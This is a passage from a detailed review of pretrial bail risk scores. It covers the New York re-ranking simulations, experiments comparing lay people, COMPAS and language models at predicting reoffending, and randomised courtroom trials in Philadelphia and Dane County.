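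Second, they recalculated the results under increasingly pessimistic assumptions. At each risk level, they used the score's predictions unchanged only up to the share of defendants whom the most lenient judges release, because those predictions had matched real outcomes. For releases beyond that share, they multiplied the predicted risk.

| Assumed risk of the further releases | Fall in missed court, same detention | Fall in detention, same missed court |
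|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times as high | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice as high | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Everyone misses court | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The last row rests on the implausibly harsh assumption that the most lenient judges never jail anyone who would have returned to court. The score still does better than the judges, but the reduction in detention shrinks by more than half and the reduction in missed court appearances by about two-fifths. The 42 percent reduction in detention, the figure that appeals most to people who want smaller jails, therefore depends more on imputed outcomes than the reduction in missed appearances does.

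The simulation also assumes that judges always follow the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people often override algorithms, and that it is unclear whether these overrides add useful information or more mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that old records cannot settle this and call for pilots in real courts. The results therefore estimate what better ranking could achieve, and a court that gives judges a score might see much smaller gains.

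### How strong would a hidden fact have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a more general way to deal with unrecorded facts. An analyst assumes that an unrecorded fact affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior, then calculates how strong those effects would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose that defendants with a certain record miss court 15 percent of the time if they have stable housing and 40 percent if they do not, and that the data do not record housing. If 20 percent of those judges release lack stable housing, the released group misses court 20 percent of the time. If 60 percent of those judges jail lack it, the jailed group would have missed court 30 percent of the time if released. Imputation would assign the jailed group the released group's 20 percent risk, so its true risk would be 1.5 times the imputed risk. An error of that size among the further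 releases barely changes the results in the table above.

*Simple rules for complex decisions*, an analysis that began with 200,000 bail cases, applied this kind of reasoning to rules for releasing defendants. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) then developed a Bayesian version in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. The older approach tests a range of assumptions about how strongly the hidden fact matters. The Bayesian version starts with loose assumptions about that strength, gives more weight to values that fit the data, and averages over them.

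Jung and colleagues started from 165,055 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office charged between 2010 and 2015. In these cases, judges chose between release on recognizance and money bail. No one can know what each defendant would have done under the other choice, so the researchers used the real cases to build artificial datasets, setting the outcomes under both choices themselves. They then hid some of the information, ran their method, and found that it recovered the true effects of a new decision rule under various conditions.

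They also found that a score can often rank people well by risk even when hidden facts make its predicted percentages wrong. A court could then make nearly the best choice of whom to release and still be surprised by how many of them missed court.

### What else judges might care about

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may be pursuing a goal that the score leaves out. Ignoring that goal can bias the comparison in the score's favor, an error Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. For example, a score that predicts missed court dates might seem better than judges who are trying to prevent violence.

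To check this, they looked at how re-ranking would change other outcomes with the same number of people in jail. They also trained a second score to predict arrests for murder, rape or robbery.

| Outcome | Change with the missed-court score | Change with the serious-violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | −24.7% | −3.4% |
| Any new arrest | −11.1% | −8.4% |
| New violent arrest | −15.0% | −42.8% |
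| New arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% | −57.3% |

Both scores do better than the judges on all four outcomes, so a hidden concern with violence cannot explain the judges' results. But the columns differ greatly, and a city has to decide which outcome matters most before it can choose a score. The three rows about arrests are also weaker evidence because arrests depend on what police do. And if other people commit the crimes that a jailed defendant would have committed, detention prevents less crime than these figures suggest.

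Racial equity is another possible goal. Under the judges' decisions, 88.9 percent of the people in jail were Black or Hispanic, compared with 90.1 percent under the missed-court score. The researchers then ranked each racial group separately and limited the number of Black and Hispanic defendants whom the rule could jail. When they kept each group's share of the jail population at the judges' level, the rule still reduced missed court by 24.6 percent. When they lowered each group's share to its share of all defendants, the rule reduced missed court by 23.0 percent. Reducing the disparity would therefore make the rule only slightly less effective, but a court that ranked defendants separately by race would probably face a constitutional challenge.

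Other goals are harder to check. Some judges may release a parent of small children because jail would do unusual harm, even though the person is likely to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues could not test this directly because their data contained nothing about work or family. They point to a randomised experiment in Philadelphia in the early 1980s, in which judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions. They argue that judges who already had good reasons for their choices would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people also follow official advice out of deference or caution.

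Jail crowding and misjudged bail made little difference to the comparison. The score did about as well when the researchers made it match the judges' release rate in each borough and each three-month period, which accounts for times when a full jail might have forced judges to release risky people. Among people released without any bail, the riskiest 1 percent missed court 59 percent of the time. Judges may have released other risky defendants by mistake, by setting bail they wrongly thought those defendants couldn't pay, but that can't explain these releases.

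Money bail also complicates the imputed outcomes. Some released defendants had money at stake, which may have brought them back to court, so similar people released without bail might be less likely to return. This affects the estimates for people whom the score would release, but not the contraction test, which only simulates jailing more defendants.

### Are judges inconsistent?

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model, the "predicted judge", to estimate the probability that a typical judge would jail each defendant. It used the same recorded facts and no data on whether defendants returned to court. Real judges also have information that the model lacks, because they see the defendant and hear the lawyers. If they used it well, they would do better than the model.

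The judges did worse than a model that predicted their own decisions. The researchers repeated the contraction test, this time detaining first the people with the highest predicted chance of being jailed. Raising detention to the level of the second most lenient group of judges in this way would have cut missed court appearances by 13.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent under the judges themselves. In general, following this model gave about half the improvement of following the risk score.

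Averaging many judges might explain this, since individual errors tend to cancel out. The researchers therefore built a separate model for each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. Detaining people according to any of these models still gave better results than the stricter judges' actual decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat irrelevant details, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, as useful evidence.

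Judges are most inconsistent with high-risk defendants. They treat low-risk defendants much alike, but treat some high-risk defendants as though they were low-risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that judges in the study released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk.

But these departures may not be noise. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers read the hearing records for a sample of decisions by judges in Harris County, Texas, that the data could not explain. Every one had an ordinary cause: a data-entry or form error, charges in another county that were missing from the dataset, or details of the case that the judge mentioned but no one had coded.

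The two findings are compatible, because a judge can have a reason for a decision and still predict badly. The New York result is also an average, so some kinds of unrecorded information may help even if most do not. For example, knowing about a pending charge in the next county would probably improve both a judge's prediction and the score's. Adding such charges to the court's data would be more useful than telling judges to ignore whatever the score leaves out.

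### Which judges make mistakes?

The New York comparisons mostly concern groups of judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022; journal publication 2024) developed a test for individual judges. A researcher does not know how a judge weighs a missed hearing against a needless stay in jail, or what private information the judge has. Rambachan therefore tests whether any combination of weights and private information could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

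Suppose that older and younger defendants face the same charge, and that a judge considers age only because it helps predict who will return to court. Out of 100 older defendants, lenient judges release 90, and nine of those miss court. If the judges had released the other ten as well, at most 19 of the 100 would have missed court.

Now suppose that a stricter judge sees 100 similar older defendants and releases 50, of whom four miss court. At most 15 of the 50 in jail, or 30 percent, would have missed court. If 45 percent of the younger defendants whom this judge releases miss court, the judge is releasing people with an average risk of 45 percent while jailing people whose average risk is at most 30 percent. No single risk threshold can justify both decisions, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

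Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be much higher, because the test assumes whatever is most favorable to judges about how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. However, the result depends on which facts about a defendant the researcher allows judges to consider for reasons other than risk. If a judge thinks jail is worse for the young than for the old, the decisions in the example might be reasonable.

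Even careful judges can make these mistakes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the prediction task as "enormously difficult for all people", because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

Rambachan also simulated replacing judges with an algorithm that averages two kinds of statistical model. Using it only where a judge makes detectable mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Using it for all decisions could be better or worse, depending on how a policymaker weighs missed court dates against detention. This conclusion is more cautious than the re-ranking results suggest, and it is consistent with the contraction test, where the best-performing policy also left some decisions to judges.

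### Other counties and later months

New York could be a special case, so Kleinberg and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties let judges consider the risk of new crime, so this score predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be rearrested. Judges released 52.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent, and 77 percent of those released missed court or were rearrested. Choosing whom to release by score would have cut such failures by 18.8 percent at the same detention rate, or detention by 24.5 percent at the same failure rate.

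These figures are weaker evidence than the New York figures. The national data do not identify judges, so the researchers could not run the contraction test, and the estimates depend on imputation. The improvements are also smaller, even though New York's judges already had a risk score. That score used six questions and was not very accurate. Among felony defendants, 7 percent of those recommended for release missed court, compared with 16 percent of those not recommended.

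The national result is evidence that the method works in many places, but it does not show that a single score would. The researchers trained a new model on the national data and tested it on other defendants from the same counties and years. They did not test the New York score in Houston, or train a score on cases from the 1990s and test it on cases from the 2000s. The main New York results have the same limitation, because the researchers divided the cases at random and so always trained the score on cases from the same period as the test cases.

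In one test, they trained the score on cases from 2008 to 2012 and applied it to cases from the first five months of 2013.

| Measure | Random split of all years | Trained on 2008–2012, tested on early 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court among the riskiest 1 percent released | 56.4% | 62.7% |
| Missed court among all defendants, at the judges' detention rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Detention rate needed to match the judges' missed-court rate | 15.3% | 13.4% |

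Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the score's advantage over judges was, if anything, larger on the later cases, and that the algorithm showed no sign of instability.

The test rules out the score becoming unreliable within months in a fairly steady court system. It provides little evidence about longer periods, because the test cases began as soon as the training cases ended. The cohort bias that Montana and colleagues found in Chicago came from differences between people born years apart, and such differences could hardly build up in five months.

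It also provides little evidence about how the score would perform under sharper changes. The court, the bail statute and the definition of a missed date were the same in the training and test periods. No one was using the score to make decisions, so the feedback effects described earlier could not occur. The data cover one city over one short period, and a reminder program, a new police policy or a new law could each have changed the result.

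### Is the improvement worth paying for?

Even a modest improvement could be valuable because jail is expensive. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated what New York would save by using a better score. Their measure is the benefit to the public divided by the net cost to the government. If a policy benefits the public and saves the government more than it costs, they count the ratio as infinite.

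One calculation assumes that New York now holds 20,000 relevant bail hearings a year and that half end in detention, which makes 10,000 detentions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a score could reduce detention by about 40 percent without more missed court appearances, which would mean 4,000 fewer detentions. Because judges will not always follow the score, the calculation counts only a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 fewer detentions a year.

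The average stay in the city's Rikers Island jail is 115 days, at an average cost of about $1,500 a day. Ludwig and colleagues count only 20 percent of that cost as savings, because the jail still needs its buildings and most of its staff when it holds one fewer prisoner. This comes to $34,500 for each detention avoided and $34.5 million a year in total. Each person who avoids jail also gains an estimated $3,200 in freedom and later earnings. The tool cost $2.7 million to build, according to news reports, and the researchers raise this to $4 million to be safe.

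The savings are so much larger than the cost that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. Avoiding about 116 detentions a year would cover the $4 million. If the reduction were only 18.5 percent instead of 40 percent, as in the worst case in the earlier table, the savings would still be about $16 million. But the tool would save nothing if judges ignored it, and it would do harm if they followed it only when it was wrong.

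The estimate also applies results from 2008 to 2013 to a court system that has since changed a great deal. The original data contain about 150,000 hearings a year, with 26 percent of defendants jailed. A state law that took effect in 2020 ended money bail for most lesser charges, which helps explain why the new calculation has only 20,000 hearings and assumes that half lead to detention. A score trained on the old mix of defendants may rank the remaining ones less well, and the old data can't establish that a 40 percent reduction is still possible.

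The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig runs, helped New York City develop a newer tool. On recent data, the old tool would have recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants, while the new one recommends it for about 84 percent of each group. Ludwig and colleagues cite this increase to argue that 1,000 fewer detentions is a cautious estimate. However, the increase also reflects where the city set the threshold for recommending release, and a recommendation leads to release only if a judge accepts it.

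To allow for changing conditions, their calculation assumes the city pays for a completely new tool every year. They consider this very conservative, because New York introduced the tool in 2019 and was still using the same algorithm in every courtroom in early 2024, after the pandemic and the new bail law. The researchers acknowledge that little is known about how well such tools carry over to other places and times, and their formal evaluation of the New York tool was still in progress when they wrote.

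## Experiments in which people predict reoffending

Judges rarely write down what they expect a defendant to do, so the New York researchers had to infer it from release decisions. In experiments, researchers ask people for their predictions directly.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical formulas usually match or beat the judgement of trained professionals, and later reviews have mostly agreed. A 1996 review by Meehl and William Grove covered 136 studies, some of them in criminal justice. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 2006 review of 41 studies called formulas "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime.

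In 1976 and 1977, 18 judges in Essex County, New Jersey, sentenced 962 people for felonies and rated how likely each was to commit new crimes, on a scale of 1 to 9. Gottfredson (1999), in *Effects of Judges' Sentencing Decisions on Criminal Careers*, traced the offenders' arrests over the next 20 years. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with whether a person was arrested again, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using facts available at sentencing, including age, race, drug use and arrest record, reached 0.48.

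That gap exaggerates the formula's advantage, because Gottfredson fitted the formula to the same offenders whose arrests it was predicting, while the judges predicted without knowing any outcomes. Gottfredson also reports that seven judges' predictions of new crime had no validity, but each judge rated only about 53 people on average. With that few cases, predictions whose true correlation with new crime was 0.22 would fail a test of statistical significance more often than not.

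The judges' ratings depended mainly on how serious the current offence was, how stable the person's life seemed, and how long their record was. *Man and machine* describes a related habit among judges deciding bail, who tend to release high-risk people when the current charge is minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it is serious.

### Lay people against COMPAS

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) challenged the consensus with an experiment on people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score. They then recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks.

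Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted, yes or no, whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, the participant learned whether it was right. Another 400 people did the same task but also saw each defendant's race, which made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

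Twenty people judged each defendant, and Dressel and Farid took the majority's answer as the group's prediction. These majorities were right 67 percent of the time and COMPAS 65.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Both were only about 13 to 15 points better than answering "no" every time, which would have been right 52 percent of the time because about 48 percent of the defendants had a new arrest.

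Individual participants did worse than majority votes, which matters for bail because a judge decides alone. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant was right 62 percent of the time, with individuals ranging from 38 to 80 percent. Majority voting cancels some individual mistakes. The models of New York judges' habits outperformed the judges themselves for a similar reason.

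Dressel and Farid also tested how much information a formula needs. A logistic regression using the same seven facts as the participants was right 66.6 percent of the time. Another using only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Dressel and Farid count 137 features in COMPAS. The result weakens the case for a secret commercial product but supports the use of formulas in general, since a court could compute a two-fact score by hand.

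The majorities and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they agreed on only 69.2 percent of defendants. In the other 308 cases, exactly one of them was right. Their accuracy rates imply that both were right in 507 cases and both wrong in 185. Someone who always knew which prediction to trust would have been right about 81 percent of the time. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) found that people were better at recognising defendants who went on to reoffend and COMPAS was better at recognising those who did not. People may simply have been more inclined to predict reoffending, since their risk ratings were also slightly higher on average.

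Bansak objected that yes-or-no accuracy is the wrong test, because courts need probabilities. He treated the share of participants who answered "yes" as the group's predicted probability and compared it with the actual arrest rate. The group's predictions were overconfident and less well calibrated than those of either of two statistical models. But the format of the question may have caused much of the error. If all 20 people think a defendant has a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, all 20 should answer "yes", and Bansak's method turns that into a prediction of 100 percent.

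Both sides of this dispute measure reoffending by arrests within two years, which depend partly on the police. The task also differs from a bail decision, which concerns the months before trial and usually takes into account the risk that the defendant will miss court.

### When people fall behind

Lin and colleagues suspected that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained only a few useful facts, participants got instant feedback, and the two outcomes were almost equally common. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions with 645 new participants, who made 32,250 predictions. Participants estimated the probability of reoffending instead of answering yes or no, and any estimate above 50 percent counted as a yes.

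The first two experiments used Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. Participants predicted any new arrest in one experiment and a new violent arrest, which is much rarer, in the other. In both, the researchers randomly chose who received feedback. For that group, they counted only each participant's last ten answers, to allow time for learning.

| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
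|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. It also casts doubt on the explanation in *Man and machine* that the lay people performed well because they received instant feedback. Without feedback, their performance fell by only two percentage points when the outcomes were evenly balanced, but by 23 points when the outcome was rare.

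The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes. COMPAS and the regression were no more accurate on violent arrests than a rule that always predicts no arrest, although they could still be useful for ranking defendants. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, using only the participants who received no feedback.

For this they added two groups of offenders from other states whom officials had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool that covers employment, drug use and other factors as well as criminal history. Some participants saw a short description of each offender, with age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw a longer one, with a sentence on each of the tool's ten risk factors, saying for example that a drinking problem had interfered with the offender's work.

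With short descriptions, people ranked offenders by risk about as well as a regression that used the same facts. Longer descriptions improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed people's. The table shows the results of using each method, with the longer descriptions, to pick the riskiest half of the group. Picking half at random would have caught about 50 percent of those who reoffended.

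| Share of reoffenders in the riskiest half | Midwestern group | Southwestern group |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and base rate | Any new arrest, 29% | Return to jail or prison, 9% |
| People without feedback | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 80% |

The midwestern group had only 311 people, so its figures are less certain than those for the 1,954 in the southwestern group.

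Even the longer descriptions were tidier than a real case file, because every sentence concerned a known risk factor. Judges also have to deal with irrelevant details and conflicting accounts, and Lin and colleagues expect people to do worse under those conditions. However, judges have experience and unrecorded information that online participants lack. Participants could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy, but unlike judges, they could not send anyone to jail and did not have to fear bad publicity about someone they had released.

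### What people do with a new base rate

Of these experiments, the one on violent arrests most resembles a change in conditions, because the defendants stay the same while the base rate falls from 48 to 11 percent. The researchers told participants the lower rate explicitly and repeatedly, but participants who got no feedback still overestimated the risk. They got about 400 of every 1,000 predictions wrong. Only 110 of every 1,000 defendants had a violent arrest, so at least 290 of those errors were false positives.

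Feedback closed about four-fifths of the gap between people and the algorithms. In 40 cases a participant would have seen only four or five violent arrests, yet seeing them helped much more than being told the number. Courts rarely give judges this kind of feedback. Lin and colleagues suggest that judges record their own risk estimates and regularly receive the results, which could correct a general tendency to overpredict risk. They think improving how judges rank defendants would be harder.

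These results do not show that algorithms adapt to change better than people do, because both algorithms were built to predict violence, the rarer outcome, before the test began. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, and Lin and colleagues trained their regression on violent arrests among 6,214 other defendants.

A fairer comparison would use a score built for the old conditions. For example, a score for any new arrest might label 480 of the 1,000 defendants high-risk, about as many as are actually arrested again, and a court might use those labels unchanged to predict violent arrests. Even if all 110 people with a violent arrest were among the 480, the other 370 would be false positives. The labels would be correct for at most 63 percent of defendants, hardly better than the predictions of people without feedback.

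Risk scores are easier to correct than people's predictions. An analyst who knows the new base rate can lower every predicted probability in an afternoon, although that will not fix the ranking if different facts now predict reoffending. Telling people the new rate was not enough to correct their predictions. But each participant faced a single base rate, so the experiment cannot show how quickly people would notice a change partway through, or whether they would notice it before an analyst did.

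### When people see the score

A risk score's accuracy matters in court only through how the judge uses the score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how 554 people on Mechanical Turk used risk scores. They took the national data on felony defendants that Kleinberg and colleagues had analysed and kept 47,141 Black and white defendants who had been released before trial. Of these, 29.8 percent missed court or were arrested again.

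Green and Chen trained a risk score on five facts about age, charge and criminal history. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools in real courts. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested, in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles included race and sex, which the score did not use. Green and Chen also showed the score's prediction to 304 participants, chosen at random, but not to the other 250.

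Participants' pay depended partly on the accuracy of their predictions. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 otherwise, the reward was 1 − (p − y)². A prediction of 50 percent earned 0.75 whatever the outcome, and a prediction of 0 or 100 percent earned nothing if it was wrong.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
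|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped, but people would have done better by copying it. Only 24 percent of those who saw it earned more than they would have by copying it. If the profiles had the same base rate as the full data, someone who answered "30 percent" for every defendant would have earned about 0.79. People without the score earned less than that, and people with it earned about the same.

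A judge who adds local knowledge to a score could in principle predict better than the judge or the score alone. The participants had no such knowledge, and Green and Chen found no strategy that beat the score. Participants who expressed more confidence in their predictions performed worse. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, though 25 cases is a small sample for judging any forecaster. Still, these participants could not do what a court expects of judges when it relies on them to notice that a score has become outdated.

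Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's predictions. If people without the score predicted an average risk of 40 percent for a defendant, the score was 60 percent, and people who saw it predicted an average of 52 percent, then the score moved predictions 12 of the 20 points between 40 and 60, an influence of 0.6. The average influence they measured was 0.61.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was nearly the same for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Seeing a higher score raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference is small, and it was not statistically significant in an analysis that used one average per defendant.

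A second, clearer pattern was that participants went above the score's prediction more often for Black defendants (30 percent) than for white ones (22 percent), and below it less often (29 percent versus 37 percent). Race itself did not explain these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants raised their predictions for defendants with longer records, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score had already counted those records, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

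The score still improved accuracy by a similar amount for both groups. Because the responses were unequal, a court cannot tell whether its decisions are fair by auditing the score alone. Judges may respond differently from the participants, since they depart from scores for legal reasons that the participants did not have to consider.

### Language models as predictors

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested three large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo the same question that the human participants had answered about Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. The models had no special training for the task, and on average their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS. They were no better than the majority votes of lay participants and predicted too many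 new arrests.

The models' answers matched the human majority for 83 to 87 percent of defendants, but matched COMPAS for only 60 to 67 percent. A court that used such a model as a second opinion might therefore get something close to a layperson's opinion. Giving the models the COMPAS scores made them more accurate.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. Telling Llama to ignore race and other protected characteristics sharply reduced the number of defendants it predicted would reoffend, and made it less accurate. Adding a photograph changed the predictions of both models that could process images, and a blank placeholder had much the same effect as a face. Mallari and colleagues attribute this to the presence of an image. However, the models were told they were judges only in the runs with images, so that instruction could be the cause. Either way, a court using such a model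 could unintentionally change the predictions by editing a form.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones have done better when given more text. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of a new arrest. GPT-5, which had no training on arrest outcomes for this task, outperformed a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables.

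The transcripts may explain much of that advantage, because the conventional model did not have them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had only the recorded facts about each defendant. Adding its predictions to those facts did not help explain reoffending, although the facts alone predicted very little.

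If the result holds in a sample larger than 113 cases, language models could use the kind of detail that judges hear and conventional scores leave out. Unlike a points table, they can also write a justification for each prediction. But Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions, so a defence lawyer could rebut every reason it gave without addressing what produced the prediction.

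## Randomised trials in courtrooms

Simulations and online experiments do not settle how real judges use risk scores. Courts in Philadelphia and Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by randomly choosing which judges or hearings would get a score.

### Philadelphia, 1981

Two criminologists, John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson, ran the Philadelphia experiment from January 1981 to March 1982. They had already studied 4,800 bail decisions by the city's Municipal Court and worked with a committee of its judges to turn the findings into guidelines. The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge seriousness and five levels of risk, reproduced in the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*. Court staff calculated the risk level by adding points for facts that predicted missed court dates and new arrests. Each cell contained a suggested decision, from release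 without payment to bail of up to $10,000. Judges could depart from the suggestion, but the court wanted them to note why.

The charge counted for more than the risk. A defendant with the least serious charge went free even in the highest-risk group, while one with the most serious charge faced bail of at least $2,000 even in the lowest-risk group. The committee intended this because its members thought a mistake about a low-risk defendant charged with rape would be worse than a mistake about a high-risk defendant charged with running an illegal lottery. The experiment therefore tested a rule that combined charge and risk, and it provides little evidence about the risk score alone.

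Goldkamp and Gottfredson chose 16 of the court's 22 judges at random, eight to use the guidelines and eight to carry on as usual. They randomised judges rather than cases because a judge who had used the guidelines in one case might remember them in the next. They then collected 120 cases from each judge, 20 in each of six classes of charge, for a total of 1,920. They followed released defendants for 90 days.

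The report describes the two groups' overall use of release, cash bail and detention as similar on the surface. The main change was in consistency. The court's president judge, Joseph Glancey, wrote in the foreword that the guidelines made bail more consistent and equitable while keeping "a firm grip" on misconduct among released defendants. Glancey had backed the project from the start, so his view is not neutral, but the court acted on it and adopted the guidelines for all its judges in spring 1982.

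Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Eight judges might all demand $1,000 from a man who would have come back to court without it. To show that the guidelines improved accuracy, the experiment would have needed to find less misconduct with the same number of people in jail, or fewer people in jail with the same misconduct. Treating similar people more alike while misconduct holds steady is a gain in fairness. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of cases suggests, because each judge supplied an eighth of a group's cases and one unusually strict judge could noticeably shift the group's average.

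### The Dane County trial

Dane County, which includes Madison, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county. Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, paid for part of the research.

At a first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money paid in advance, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail-bond companies, so a defendant given cash bail must deposit the full amount. A local decision rule turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other, but the commissioner can ignore it.

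*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were randomised. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated a PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

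Imai and colleagues analysed the first year of cases, with a year of follow-up. They included only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 people.

| Decision or outcome | No PSA (943 people) | PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to about $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
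| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The missed-court figures also depend on how researchers count. In a later analysis of updated data on the same 1,891 people, the share who missed court was 18 percent rather than 29 percent.

The totals were nearly identical, but the mix of people who got cash bail changed. A later paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), sorts the cases by the PSA's recommendation, whether or not the commissioner saw it.

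| PSA recommendation | Got cash bail, PSA withheld | Got cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Commissioners who saw the PSA printout were stricter with people it marked as risky and more lenient with the rest, and the two changes cancelled out. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases, compared with 69.9 percent when commissioners could not see it.

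### Did the PSA change decisions about the right people?

Imai and colleagues wanted to know whether the shift helped. They divided defendants into three types, using new arrests as the example:

- Safe people will not be arrested again whatever the commissioner decides.
- Preventable cases will be arrested again only if the commissioner releases them.
- Risky people will be arrested again either way.

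A useful score should lead to more detention of preventable cases and less detention of safe people. Nobody can tell which type a given person is, because the records show what happened under only one decision. But randomisation makes the mix of types the same in both groups, apart from chance, and so some facts about each type can be worked out from averages:

extra share of preventable cases detained = (arrest rate without PSA − arrest rate with PSA) / (share arrested if all were released − share arrested if all were detained)

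For example, suppose that 30 percent of defendants would be arrested again if released and 10 percent would be arrested even if detained. Then 20 percent are preventable cases. If showing judges the PSA lowered the arrest rate from 25 to 23 percent, they must have detained additional preventable cases amounting to 2 percent of all defendants, or a tenth of all preventable cases.

The trial measures the numerator of this fraction directly, but the denominator requires a guess about what people would have done under the other decision. Imai and colleagues estimated the denominator by assuming that their data contained everything that influenced both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's behavior. They knew this was doubtful because the data left out much of what the lawyers said, so they added a sensitivity analysis. They also assumed that detention or higher bail never causes an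 offence. This assumption is doubtful too, given the evidence that a week in jail can make people more likely to be arrested again.

Under these assumptions, the PSA may have made commissioners more lenient with women of every type and stricter with risky men. It appears to have widened an existing gap between the sexes and had little effect on racial differences. These findings are tentative, especially for women, who made up only 400 of the 1,891 people.

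### The final report

The full results came out in January 2024, four years after the last randomised hearing. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change was easy to see among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest.

| Decision for people with a new-arrest score of 5 | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
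|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

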